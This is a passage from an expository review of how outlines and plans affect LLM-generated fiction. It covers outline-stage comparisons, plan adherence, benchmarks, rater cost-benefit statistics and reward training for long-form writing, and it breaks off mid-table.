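*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (August 2026) does this for seven systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Four plan in stages: SuperWriter, DOME, StoryWriter (which plans a story as linked events) and CogWriter (which plans it block by block). The other three are baselines. One makes a single call to the model, one adds an instruction to think step by step, and one has the model criticise and revise its own work.

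An LLM judge scores the outlines, then scores the prose that the model writes from them using two sets of six criteria, HANNA and WriteJudge. Both sets include relevance, coherence and creativity. HANNA also includes empathy, surprise and complexity, while WriteJudge includes clarity, specificity and tone.

| System | Outline (1–5) | Prose, HANNA (0–10) | Prose, WriteJudge (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
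| SuperWriter | 4.36 | 6.50 | 6.61 |
| CogWriter | 3.65 | 5.69 | 6.00 |
| DOME | 3.59 | 5.57 | 6.08 |
| StoryWriter | 3.55 | 5.74 | 6.19 |
| Self-revision | 3.03 | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Step-by-step instruction | 2.95 | 5.93 | 6.17 |
| Single call | 2.76 | 6.07 | 6.70 |

The single call comes last for outlines, but first for prose on WriteJudge and second on HANNA. SuperWriter does well on all three measures.

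The study reports rank correlations, which compare two orderings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlations range from 0.45 to 0.58 for three pairs of related qualities, such as outline consistency and prose coherence, and the correlation for overall quality on WriteJudge is 0.43.

These figures do not match the averages in the table, where the seven outline scores have a rank correlation of 0.00 with the HANNA scores and −0.29 with the WriteJudge scores. An appendix contains another set of outline scores, on a ten-point scale, in which CogWriter comes last and the single call comes fourth. With those scores, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.57. The study therefore supports either a moderate relationship or none, depending on which set of outline scores is used.

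The number of items behind the reported correlations is also unclear. The appendix gives about 89, but the model wrote only 63 texts, nine for each of the seven systems, so there cannot be 89 pairs of outline and prose. If the correlations compare the seven systems, they would need to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none does. With 63 independent texts, 0.25 would be enough, but these texts are not independent because they come from seven systems and a handful of source texts.

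The outlines also differ from plans in the usual sense because each system extracted them from an existing text, such as a chapter of a novel. The judge scored each outline largely on how fully and faithfully it covered the source. An outline of Dana's story could get top marks for listing every event, even if the events were dull. A developer choosing between new outlines wants to know instead which events would make a good story.

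Several other weaknesses affect the ranking:

- The prose scores rest on six source texts, two of which are academic or business writing. The list of completed runs includes only five of the six.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the outlines, the prose and the scores. A check against human scores covered four samples.
- The systems differ from the originals. SuperWriter ran without its revision stage, CogWriter without its constraints, and StoryWriter without its writing agent.
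- The three baselines supposedly work without an outline, yet each has an outline score. A bug also left Chinese placeholder text in some of their English prompts, which may have lowered those scores.
- The prose scores vary widely from text to text. The gap of 0.70 between the first and last systems on WriteJudge has a standard error of about 0.75, so the whole order could be due to chance.

The study calls its results directional. They are too weak to show either that outline scores predict prose quality or that a model writes better without a plan.

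### Comparing systems and comparing outlines

Suppose a larger study found a solid correlation of 0.5 across systems. This would help a developer choose a system, but it might not help one who already has a system and ten outlines of Dana's story. In this invented example, three systems each write three outlines and one book from each outline:

| System | Outline ratings | Book ratings | Average outline | Average book |
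|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 2, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 8, 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Z | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 6, 9 | 8 | 8 |

The systems' average outline ratings and average book ratings have a correlation of 1. Across all nine books, the correlation is 0.68, but within each system it is zero. In system Z, for example, the lowest-rated and highest-rated outlines both lead to books rated 9, so a developer who picks the highest-rated outline does not get a better book.

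Ratings of outlines and prose can easily rise together even if the outlines have no effect on the prose. One system may use a stronger model than another, and the stronger model writes both better outlines and better sentences. The seven systems in the 2026 comparison share a model, but they differ in other ways. For a single chapter, SuperWriter produced 6,596 characters on average and the single call produced 2,419. If the judge gives higher scores to detailed writing, writing at length could raise SuperWriter's scores for both outlines and prose.

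The correlation across systems could also understate how much better outlines help. A system with poor outlines but good prose, which the single call may be, lowers the correlation, even if better outlines lead to better stories within that system.

Even where outlines do matter, the correlation within a system will usually be lower, because outlines by one model from one premise have so much in common. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the correlation is r in a varied set of outlines, and the ratings in a narrower set spread only u times as widely, the correlation in the narrower set is

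r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

assuming that the relationship is linear and the other influences on the books stay the same. With r at 0.5 and half the spread, the correlation falls to 0.28. With a quarter of the spread, it falls to 0.14. Thennal and Hatzel's finding that a model's second story usually stays very close to its first suggests that the spread can be small.

Most of the earlier evidence that plans matter has the same limitation. For example, CONCOCT's evenly paced outlines led to somewhat better paced stories, but the experiment compared two planners, not better and worse outlines from the same planner. Gurung and Lapata's correlation of 0.33 is closer to what a developer needs, because it links the scores of particular plans to readers' preferences for particular chapters. But those scores measured how well a plan predicted an existing chapter, and nobody had rated the plans.

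### What the prose ignores

A rater may be right that an outline has an excellent ending, but that rating doesn't apply to the book if the model writes a different ending. The validity of a plan rating therefore depends on how closely the model follows the plan, as well as on the rater.

Plan adherence can be low even in a model that has learned from thousands of matching plans and novels. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, describe such a model, built at the company Pageshift Entertainment. They started from about 6,000 public-domain books and worked backwards from each text to a plan, which they call a planning scaffold:

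1. A language model divides each chapter into scenes and scores every scene from 0 to 100 on seven features, including action, dialogue and pacing.
2. It summarises the scenes in bullet points, typically of 10 to 20 words.
3. It combines these into chapter summaries, and adds notes on the characters and the writing style.
4. It condenses the chapter summaries into a plan for the whole book, with story arcs, the characters' roles, the rules of the invented world and about 35 points on style.
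5. It writes a short preview of the book and a prompt that a user might have sent to ask for it.

Training runs in the opposite direction, with the 14-billion-parameter model receiving the prompt and learning to write the plan, then the novelist's original chapters. In the median book, the plan takes up 43 per cent of all the tokens and the novel 57 per cent, so a rater who read the entire plan instead of the novel would have only about a quarter less to read.

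To see whether the finished model follows its own plans, Zierstek and colleagues gave it 360 new prompts, 240 for original fiction and 120 for fan fiction. They scored how well each stage carried out the one before it:

| Stage | Original fiction | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Preview follows the prompt | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Book plan follows the preview | 54.2% | 28.1% |
| First chapter follows the book plan | 39.2% | 31.1% |

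The percentages are converted from a scale of 1 to 7, where 1 is 0 per cent and 7 is 100 per cent. A score of 50 per cent therefore means a rating of 4, not that half the planned events occur. The last row is also hard to interpret, because a first chapter cannot cover the plan for an entire book.

The scores for individual chapters are a fairer test, since each compares a chapter with its own plan. Chapter 1 scores 73.1 per cent and chapter 2 scores 65.4 per cent. Later scores tend to be lower, with some as low as 37.2 per cent, and the last chapter measured scores 50.8 per cent. Part of the drop from chapter 1 to chapter 2 occurs because the model plans and writes chapter 1 straight after the book plan, and only then plans the remaining chapters. Zierstek and colleagues consider the later scores too low for reliable book-length writing.

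The model still seems to draw on the plan, even when it fails to carry it out. Zierstek and colleagues also measured the model's attention, which indicates how strongly it draws on each earlier part of the text as it writes. Even late in a book, roughly half of the attention went to the plan and other material from before the current chapter, and the rest stayed within the chapter.

A simple model can estimate how closely the quality of a book's plot would follow the quality of the plot in its outline. It assumes that all the events in an outline contribute equally and independently to the quality of the plot, and that the writer includes a share *a* of them and replaces the rest with inventions that vary just as much in quality. The correlation between the quality of the two plots is then *a*. Annotators found 58.5 per cent of the smallest outline events in DOC's stories, which would put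 the correlation at about 0.59.

The rating can also go wrong because the rater may misjudge the outline's plot, and because a good plot does not guarantee a good book. For illustration, the rater's scores might correlate at 0.8 with the quality of the outline's plot, and the quality of the book's plot might correlate at 0.7 with the quality of the whole book. With plan adherence at 0.59, the validity of the rating would then be 0.8 × 0.59 × 0.7, or about 0.33. (The 0.8 and 0.7 are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the errors are unrelated.) Raising plan adherence to 100 per cent would lift the validity to 0.56 without any change in the raters.

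Ignoring the plan doesn't always hurt the prose. On seven tests of the first chapter, such as whether a mystery stays open, Zierstek and colleagues' model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. They designed the tests themselves, so the comparison should be read with some caution, but it shows that a chapter can score well by a reasonable standard while following the book plan poorly.

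The model also has a fault that rating its plans could not reveal. If it writes for long enough, it eventually gets stuck repeating itself, and a better outline would not prevent this.

### One synopsis and twenty-four writers

Differences between texts written from the same plan give some idea of how much depends on the writing. Wan and Chen's two methods, for instance, produced different numbers of contradictions from the same outlines. *WebNovelBench* covers far more writers, but with much shorter texts.

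For *WebNovelBench*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026) collected 4,000 popular Chinese web novels and had a language model summarise each of ten consecutive chapters from every novel. Each synopsis lists the main characters, the plot points in order and the important settings. They chose 100 novels, one from each percentile of quality, and gave the 1,000 synopses to 24 models. Most of the models wrote 800 to 1,200 words from each synopsis.

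DeepSeek-V3 scored the texts from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Lin and colleagues combined these into one score and worked out where each text would rank among the human novels. The averages for four of the models show the range:

| Model | Percentile among human novels | Literary devices | Distinctive dialogue | Coherence between scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 99.9 | 4.52 | 3.83 | 4.25 |
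| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 98.7 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 3.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3, earlier version | 64.1 | 2.86 | 3.08 | 3.43 |
| GLM-4-9B | 7.7 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 2.93 |

With the same plan, a text can rank near the bottom of the human range or at the top, depending on which model writes it. Even two versions of DeepSeek-V3 are 35 percentile points apart.

The order of the models seems fairly reliable. GPT-4.1 ranked them in almost the same order as DeepSeek-V3, with a correlation of 0.99. Three people also scored a small sample, with the models in groups of five, and largely agreed with the automatic ranking (0.93 on average).

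However, the criteria favour differences in style. One counts metaphors and symbols, another counts sensory descriptions, and none measures the quality of the plot. The models also received the criteria before writing. In one synopsis, a hero's spirit double slaps an arrogant enemy. GLM-4-9B describes the slap in a plain sentence, while in Qwen's version each slap makes the clouds collapse into lotus petals. A judge who counts metaphors will prefer Qwen's version, though some readers might prefer GLM's.

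The range between models also exaggerates the uncertainty for a developer who has already chosen one. That developer needs to know how much drafts by the same model differ, which Lin and colleagues do not report. Ten of the 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier, already scored above the 96th percentile. If current models are more uniformly good at writing, the plan may account for a larger share of the remaining differences.

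*WebNovelBench* could help estimate that share. Every model wrote from every synopsis, so the 24,000 texts can be used to compare synopses as well as models. Lin and colleagues average the scores over all the synopses, which hides the differences between them. With the individual scores, one could check whether some synopses lead to better texts whichever model writes them, and whether synopses of the better human novels do so more often.

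### Editing the plan or the prose

Another way to compare the plan with the prose is to let people improve one or the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng (2019), in *Plan, Write, and Revise*, built a system that turns a title into a plan, which is a short list of phrases, and then turns the plan into a very short story. They recruited 30 people for each version of the experiment and gave them five minutes to work with the system. Other people then rated the stories from 1 to 5:

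| What people could change | Overall | Creativity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| The plan | 3.21 | 3.27 | 3.88 | 3.65 |
| The prose | 3.70 | 4.04 | 3.96 | 4.24 |
| Both | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.93 | 3.83 |

Working on the plan improved the overall score by 0.87 points, which is 64 per cent of the improvement from working on the prose. The share was 95 per cent for relevance and 43 per cent for creativity. This fits the view that an outline determines what a story is about, but much of the story's interest depends on how it is told.

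People who could change both the plan and the prose did slightly worse than people who could change only the prose. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that five minutes may have been too little time to learn two tools.

The experiment probably understates the value of a good plan today. Its story model, a small neural network of a kind researchers have since largely abandoned, often ignored unusual phrases in the plan, and many participants complained about this. Five minutes of planning is also hard to compare with five minutes of writing, because people who worked on the prose could write good sentences themselves. And the participants edited plans, whereas a rater only scores or selects them. A person who changes "Dana learns the truth" to "Dana tests the weighbridge with a load of known weight" adds an idea that was not in any of the model's candidates.

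Participants' ratings of their own stories may be misleading, which matters for designing a better test. People who worked on the plan rated their stories 3.36 for quality, and people who worked on the prose rated theirs 3.17, but independent readers ranked the two groups in the opposite order. Someone who helped shape an outline may see its merits in the story more easily than a reader who has only the story.

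### Separating the plan from the execution

None of these studies takes many outlines from one system, has the system write several drafts of each, and obtains independent ratings of both. Such an experiment would measure the validity of plan ratings directly. It could work like this:

1. One system writes five outlines for each of 20 premises, and the researchers keep all 100, including the bad ones.
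2. The system writes three stories of about 3,000 words from each outline.
3. One group of people rates the outlines. Another group, who have not seen the outlines, rates the 300 stories in random order, with at least two readers per story.
4. Annotators check how much of each outline its stories carry out.

Writing stories from the bad outlines as well as the promising ones avoids restriction of range. Outlines should be compared within the same premise, because a fresh premise could raise the ratings of both the outline and the story and make the raters seem better at judging outlines than they are. With 100 outlines, a correlation of about 0.3 would have a standard error of roughly 0.1, small enough to distinguish a useful rating from a worthless one. Two readings of every story would take about 125 hours.

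The repeated drafts can show how much of the variance in quality comes from the plan and how much from its execution. An invented example uses three outlines of Dana's story: A (the calibration book on the counter), B (the vague conspiracy) and C (the false certificate).

| Outline | Scores of three drafts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 6 | 7 |
| B | 4, 5, 3 | 4 |
| C | 9, 6, 6 | 7 |

Drafts of the same outline differ with an average variance of 1.67, which comes from the execution. The three averages have a variance of 3.00, but some of that is luck in drafting too. With three drafts per outline, luck contributes 1.67 / 3, or 0.56, which leaves 2.44 for the outlines themselves. The share that belongs to the plan is then

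2.44 / (2.44 + 1.67) = 0.59

The square root of this share, 0.77, is the highest validity that any rating of these outlines could have. A rater who knew exactly how good the stories from each outline would be on average still could not foresee which draft of C would score 9. (Disagreement between readers counts as execution here. Having at least two readers per story allows the researchers to estimate it and take it out.)

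The plan could account for almost none or almost all of the variance in story quality, and the best use of the raters' time depends on how much. If it accounts for 10 per cent, no rating of outlines can correlate with story quality above 0.32, and the developer would do better to generate several drafts and choose among them. If it accounts for 60 per cent but the ratings correlate with story quality at only 0.2, the outlines matter and the raters are misjudging them, so asking more specific questions might help. If the system follows little of the outline when it writes the story, that is the first thing to fix.

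The answer would hold only for the system and story length tested. A novel has more room than a 3,000-word story for contradictions between distant chapters, so execution could matter more in a novel. But the plan could also matter more, because a plot hole may annoy readers more after 300 pages than after ten.

SuperWriter's training method already produces most of the necessary data. It generates 60 texts from five plans, and an LLM judge scores the texts. Those scores are enough to calculate the plan's share of the variance in quality, as measured by that judge. Measuring validity as well would only require rating the five plans.

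## What plan ratings and book ratings cost, and how much each tells

Nobody has measured the accuracy of plan ratings well, but a developer can calculate how accurate they would have to be to be useful. A rater can read dozens of outlines in the time it takes to read one novel, so plan ratings can be much less accurate than book ratings and still lead to a better book.

### Reading time

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English fiction silently at an average of 260 words a minute. At that rate, a 100,000-word novel takes 6.4 hours. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute, so they would need 5.2 to 8.3 hours.

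Most of the participants were university students, and other adults may be slower. In one study that tested both, students averaged 248 words a minute and a community sample averaged 218. Brysbaert had expected people to read faster in short tests than in long ones but found no evidence of this, which gives some support for applying the rate to a whole novel. Skimming doesn't help much, because nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At that speed a 100,000-word novel takes an hour and 40 minutes, so a rater who finishes one in an hour and a half has not read it properly.

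A 1,500-word outline takes just under six minutes to read. If thinking and filling in a form take another four minutes, which is a guess, a rater needs about 10 minutes per outline. A rater could therefore rate 38 outlines in the time one novel takes. Rating plans saves less time when the plans are longer, and it saves almost none with Pageshift's model, whose plans are almost as long as its novels.

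Generating the candidates also takes compute. Wan and Chen's system can plan a novel in about four model calls, while writing one takes an average of 154. Planning 78 novels would therefore take about as many calls as writing two, though the planning calls are much shorter.

### What readers notice in a finished book

*AutoFiction* (2026) presents a platform with 41 AI-written books in various genres. Readers can review a whole book, comment on a chapter or annotate a single paragraph, and the platform also records signals such as reading time. According to the initial feedback, the novels contain interesting concepts and descriptions but often lack long-range coherence and are poorly written. Readers complained of repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

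Someone rating outlines could have judged the concepts and some of the coherence, but not the descriptions, the details or the dialogue. Annotations also help with credit assignment. If a reader of Dana's story marks the fourth soup joke as tiresome and the confrontation with Milan as too sudden, the developer knows which passages to fix.

Reading time is the easiest of these signals to collect, because readers don't have to write anything and even those who give up contribute data. But someone who stops in chapter 3 has no opinion of the ending, and may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the story.

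One person's score is also a poor guide to what other readers will think. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 340,000 Goodreads reviews of 600 new novels and corrected for two distortions before training a model on them. People with moderate opinions are less likely to write reviews, so Yang and Jin removed reviews until the mix of scores in each book's reviews matched the mix in all its ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous readers. If a reader gives a novel 4 stars but averages 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the novel is one standard deviation below that reader's usual score. If the platform's average were, say, 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted score would be 3.

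### Judging a finished book without reading it all

A developer can reduce the cost of a book rating by having people read a summary or having a model read the book. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes an early book-summarising model by Wu and colleagues. People who had read the books rated 5 per cent of its summaries 6 out of 7, about the average for summaries written by people, and another 15 per cent 5 out of 7. The summaries often left out important details, but the model was a version of GPT-3, so current models should do better. Even a good summary of Dana's story, however, would mention the calibration book and omit most of the soup jokes, so someone who read only the summary could not rate those jokes.

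Yang and Jin tested how well language models can judge whole novels. They compared the models' scores for 150 of the books with the average ratings on Goodreads, using four ways of getting through the text:

- **One pass:** the model reads the entire book and then scores it.
- **By chapter:** the model scores each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones to hand, and a program averages the scores.
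- **Incrementally:** the model revises its review and scores after every chapter.
- **From a summary:** the model reads a plot summary, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts of the prose.

They also trained NovelCritique, a small model that scores books from summaries, on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 novels.

| Method | Kendall's τ | Pairs of books in the right order | Approximate correlation |
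|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one pass | 0.055 | 53% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, incrementally | 0.109 | 55% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o, from a summary | 0.134 | 57% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, by chapter | 0.152 | 58% | 0.24 |
| NovelCritique, from a summary | 0.277 | 64% | 0.42 |

Kendall's τ is the share of book pairs that the model and the readers put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column gives the equivalent ordinary correlation, assuming normally distributed scores. With 150 books, τ has a standard error of about 0.055, so the ranking of the four methods tested with GPT-4o is uncertain. The one-pass test covered only the books short enough for the model to process at once. GPT-4o's scores also varied from run to run, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs.

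The models tended to write favorable reviews. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars. Llama 3.1-8B rated its characters 4.0, while NovelCritique, which was built from the same Llama model, rated them 3.0 in a review that described the heroine's growth as incomplete.

Yang and Jin suggest that authors could use the summary method before finishing a book, by submitting the plot, the character designs and a sample of the prose. They write that such early scores "can closely estimate judgments of their finished work", but they tested only summaries of finished novels. Every event in such a summary is already in the book, whereas a model may not follow its outline when it writes the book.

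Yang and Jin's other encouraging result for plan ratings is that scores for plot and characters correlated more closely with readers' ratings than scores for writing did. When GPT-4o scored the summaries, τ was 0.153 for plot, 0.178 for characters and 0.045 for writing. Yang and Jin think most of the novels were similar in writing quality, which may not be true of novels by language models. GPT-4o may also be bad at judging prose from excerpts. NovelCritique's scores for writing did almost as well as its scores for plot (0.241 and 0.271).

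Models also have trouble judging shorter stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 1,133 items, each containing a premise and four stories. The model has to pick the preferred story, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right 66.3 per cent of the time, the best result among existing models. Several reward models trained for general use did worse than guessing, and the worst scored 14.9 per cent.

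Existing models did particularly badly when the preferred story was by a person and the alternatives were by models. Training a writing model on such judgements could teach it to write less like a person. The test may even overstate how well LLM judges perform, because four LLMs ranked most of the model-written stories before people checked the results.

Training on suitable data helps, as it did for NovelCritique. Xia and colleagues trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it picked the preferred story 75.0 per cent of the time. They also had it choose the best of 16 stories for each premise, using stories that people had ranked. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, it chose the lower-ranked story less than 30 per cent of the time. A model wrote each of these stories in a single response, so the results may not carry over to novels.

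### The value of choosing

Suppose a developer rates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating. If quality and ratings follow a normal distribution, the chosen book will be better than a randomly picked one by an average of

expected gain = r × e(n) × σ

Here r is the correlation between the rating and true quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality among the books, and e(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. "True quality" can mean the average opinion of a very large number of readers.

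Skufca and ben-Avraham (2015), in *Sampling with Costs*, derive the formula for problems such as deciding how many job candidates to interview. The same steps work for ten novels. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1, and let the reader's rating add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.75:

1. The ratings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²), or 1.25, and their correlation with quality is 1/1.25, or 0.8.
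2. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the winning novel's rating is 1.54 × 1.25, or 1.92, above the mean.
3. Some of this lead is luck. On average, a novel's quality is above the mean by only 0.8², or 64 per cent, of its rating's lead.
4. The expected gain is therefore 0.64 × 1.92, or 1.23, which is the same as 0.8 × 1.54 × 1.

For plan ratings, r is their validity. The luck then includes everything after the outline that makes the book better or worse, such as whether the prose describes a steamed-up window or a pounding heart.

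The gain rises in proportion to r but very slowly with n, the number of candidates. Skufca and ben-Avraham give 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.38 for seventy, so seven times as many candidates raise the gain by only 55 per cent. The first few candidates matter much more. Skufca and ben-Avraham prove that three candidates always give one and a half times the gain of two, so a developer who can read two novels should try to read a third.

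### Two novels or 78 outlines

In 13 hours, a reader can rate either two novels or 78 outlines. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- A novel takes 6.4 hours to rate and an outline takes 10 minutes.
- One reader's rating of a novel has a correlation of 0.8 with its true quality.
- The two novels come from different outlines, and their quality varies as much as that of novels written from the 78 outlines.
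- Ratings and quality follow a normal distribution.

Reading two novels and keeping the better one gives an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.56 × σ, or 0.45σ. Rating 78 outlines and writing a novel from the best gives an expected gain of r × 2.42 × σ, where r is the validity of the plan ratings. The two gains are equal when r is 0.19. Rating outlines gains 0.73σ if r is 0.3, which is more than reading two novels does, but only 0.24σ if r is 0.1.

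Adding the cost of generation changes little. If a reader costs $20 an hour, a novel $50 to generate and an outline 25 cents (all invented prices), the two novels cost about $356 in total and the outlines about $330, including one finished novel.

The figure of 0.8 for the validity of book ratings may be too high. If two readers' ratings of the same books correlate at ρ, one reader's ratings correlate at √ρ with the average rating of a great many readers. A validity of 0.8 therefore requires two readers' ratings to correlate at 0.64, and the low agreement among Gurung and Lapata's readers suggests that the real correlation is lower. If book ratings had a validity of 0.5, plan ratings would need a validity of only 0.12.

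Longer outlines don't change the result much either. A 6,000-word outline takes 23 minutes to read and the same four minutes to judge, or 27 minutes in all. The reader would rate 28 of them, and the necessary validity would rise to 0.22.

The size of the budget matters much more:

| Hours | Novels | Outlines | Gain from novels | Validity that outlines need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 | 78 | 0.45σ | 0.19 |
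| 32 | 5 | 192 | 0.93σ | 0.34 |
| 64 | 10 | 385 | 1.23σ | 0.42 |
| 128 | 20 | 769 | 1.49σ | 0.47 |

Going from 2 novels to 20 more than triples the gain from reading novels. Going from 78 outlines to 769 increases the gain from reading outlines by less than a third, because the first 78 already cover most of the useful range. So the low threshold of 0.19 applies only to a developer who has time to read very little. If the outline accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in quality, validity cannot exceed 0.32, and a developer with 32 hours would gain more from reading novels.

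With many hours available, it can be better to have several people rate each outline. Thirteen hours of reading is enough to rate 78 outlines once each, or 26 outlines by three people each. Rating only 26 lowers e(n) from 2.42 to 1.98, but averaging three scores raises the validity. If the raters' scores correlate at 0.3, validity rises by 37 per cent and the gain by 12 per cent. Above a correlation of about 0.5, the extra opinions add too little, and rating 78 outlines once each is better.

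A model that rates finished books could make human reading time less important. If NovelCritique's correlation of 0.42 held for novels by language models, the developer could generate ten, keep the one it scored highest, and expect a gain of 0.42 × 1.54, or 0.65σ. That would be more than the gain from having a person read two novels. But the correlation was measured on published novels, and *StoryAlign* gives reason to doubt that a judge trained on one kind of story will do as well on another.

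### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the rating separates excellent outlines from good ones as well as it separates good from bad, which may be false. Suppose a rater can recognise the worst third of outlines, such as the vague one about a conspiracy, but can't tell which of the rest is best. If this rater's validity is 0.3, the formula predicts a gain of 0.73σ from 78 outlines. The real gain is 0.21σ, the average advantage of the better two thirds, and it would be nearly the same with five outlines. Two novels would be the better choice even though 0.3 is well above the threshold.

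The rater may also give the top scores to the wrong outlines. Among 78 candidates, some are likely to appeal to the rater for reasons that have little to do with the book, such as a promise of a devastating twist. On a scale from 1 to 5, several outlines may get a 5, and the rater would then have to choose among them at random.

Skufca and ben-Avraham point out that if a few items are vastly better than the rest, the best of n candidates improves much faster with n than the normal distribution predicts. Successful novels may be like this. If so, searching through many candidates would be worthwhile, but only if raters could identify the rare great one, and they may not be able to do that from an outline.

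Reading the novels also reveals serious defects that outline ratings can't predict. Suppose that one novel in five gets stuck repeating itself, whatever its outline. A developer who rates 78 outlines and publishes the novel written from the best one, unread, has a 20 per cent chance of publishing a defective book. If the developer reads two novels instead, there is only a 4 per cent chance that neither is usable, and the developer will know when that happens. The average gain does not reflect this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to sell the book.

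It is still unclear whether real plan ratings are above or below the threshold, because existing correlations between outline and prose scores mostly compare whole systems.

### Screening outlines and reading a few books

A developer with 26 hours for rating can use half of them to rate 78 outlines and the other half to read and rate two finished novels. The novels can be two drafts of the top-rated outline, or one draft of each of the top two.

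The table compares these options with spending all the time on novels or on outlines. It keeps the earlier assumptions and adds that plan ratings have a validity of 0.3 and that the outline accounts for 40 per cent of the variance in quality:

| How the reader spends 26 hours | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Rates 156 outlines; nobody reads the resulting novel | 0.80σ |
| Reads four novels from four random outlines | 0.82σ |
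| Rates 78 outlines, then reads two drafts of the best | 1.04σ |
| Rates 78 outlines, then reads one draft each of the best two | 1.09σ |

Both mixed designs do better than the others because they avoid spending time where it adds least. Doubling the number of outlines from 78 to 156 would add only 0.07σ, while reading two drafts of the best outline adds 0.31σ, because drafts of the same outline still differ in everything the outline left open.

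Writing one draft from each of the best two outlines does slightly better still, because the rater may have been wrong about which outline is best. If outlines account for only 10 per cent of the variance, writing two drafts from the same outline does slightly better instead. With both methods, someone has read the book that the developer keeps.

The mixed design, with one draft each of the best two outlines, beats reading four novels only when validity exceeds about 0.17. At a validity of 0.1 it gives 0.67σ, so the developer would do better to read four novels and skip the outlines.

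This makes it important to check the plan rater. The two novels can't show whether a low-rated outline would have produced one just as good, because both come from highly rated outlines. For each project, the developer can have the same reader rate a third novel, written from the lowest-rated outline. With a validity of 0.3, the novel from the best outline should be better by 1.45σ on average. Single pairs vary too much to be conclusive, but after six projects the expected difference is about twice its standard error. The six extra novels take 38 hours to read.

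A rater who can only recognise bad outlines would also pass this test. Writing the third novel from a middle-ranked outline would expose the problem, but the expected difference is half as large, so a check of the same precision takes about 23 projects and nearly 150 hours of reading. A first check on 3,000-word stories would be quicker, though the result may not hold for novels.

The readers' comments can improve the plan rating as well as test it. If a reader objects that no farmer in Dana's story tried another scale for eleven years, the developer can check whether the outline has the same gap. If it does, the rater's form needs a question about why nobody discovered the secret sooner. If the outline explains this but the chapters leave it out, the problem is in the writing.

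## Training on rewards for parts and on one reward for the whole

Picking the best of 78 outlines doesn't teach the model to write better ones. For that, a developer has to train the model, using rewards for the finished text, its parts or both. Models can learn to plan from a single reward at the end, even though it doesn't show whether a bad story came from a bad plan.

### Learning to plan from a final reward

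Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on writing requests from real users. They told one version to plan at length in a separate thinking section before writing, and told the other to write straight away. The reward had three parts:

- **Length:** the full reward for a text within the expected range, and less for one that is too short or too long.
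- **Quality:** the score of a reward model trained on people's choices between texts.
- **Format:** a check that the required sections are there, with a penalty for repetition.

The format check requires a thinking section but ignores what the plan says. The planning version started badly, with quality scores near zero, because it first had to learn the format. It later overtook the other version:

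| Measure | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Write (Elo rating) | 668 | 1221 |
| WritingBench, all fields (1–10) | 8.04 | 8.12 |
| WritingBench, literature and art (1–10) | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The two benchmarks give different estimates of how much planning helped. On the usual Elo scale, the 553-point lead on Arena-Write means winning 96 per cent of comparisons, while the WritingBench scores hardly differ. Qwen2.5-72B was the judge for Arena-Write, and Wu and colleagues had also built their quality reward model on it. Part of the Elo gap may therefore reflect how well each version learned to write what Qwen2.5-72B rates highly.

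The thinking section grew longer during training and then levelled off. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain length the model drafts whole paragraphs in advance, which uses up context without improving the text much.

A better final text doesn't prove that the plans were good. Thinking also gives the model more computation before it writes, and the benchmarks score only the finished text. In one example, the finished LongWriter-Zero model's plan for a ghost story says that the narrator's mother died giving birth to the narrator, and it includes a reminder to keep the logic clear. In the story, the narrator remembers the mother humming lullabies and rocking her child to sleep. A plan rater could not have caught this mistake, because it first appears in the prose.

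### Scoring whole stories with a detailed rubric

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) also rewards only the finished text, but its judge scores that text in much more detail. The judge awards up to 100 points for six strengths, including narrative arc, character and voice, and deducts up to 151 for ten faults, including predictability, contradictions and over-explanation. It can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric leaves out.

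All this detail is combined into one number, which still doesn't show which scene lost points. The model plans in a thinking section, as LongWriter-Zero does, with no separate reward for the plan.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,388 prompts that they had derived from published short stories. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories, and the researchers added the published one to the group. When the model's own stories all score about the same, the published story usually still scores higher and gives the model something to learn from. GPT-5.4 then scored new stories using the same rubric:

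| Training | All lengths | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Whole-story reward | 49.7 | 37.7 |
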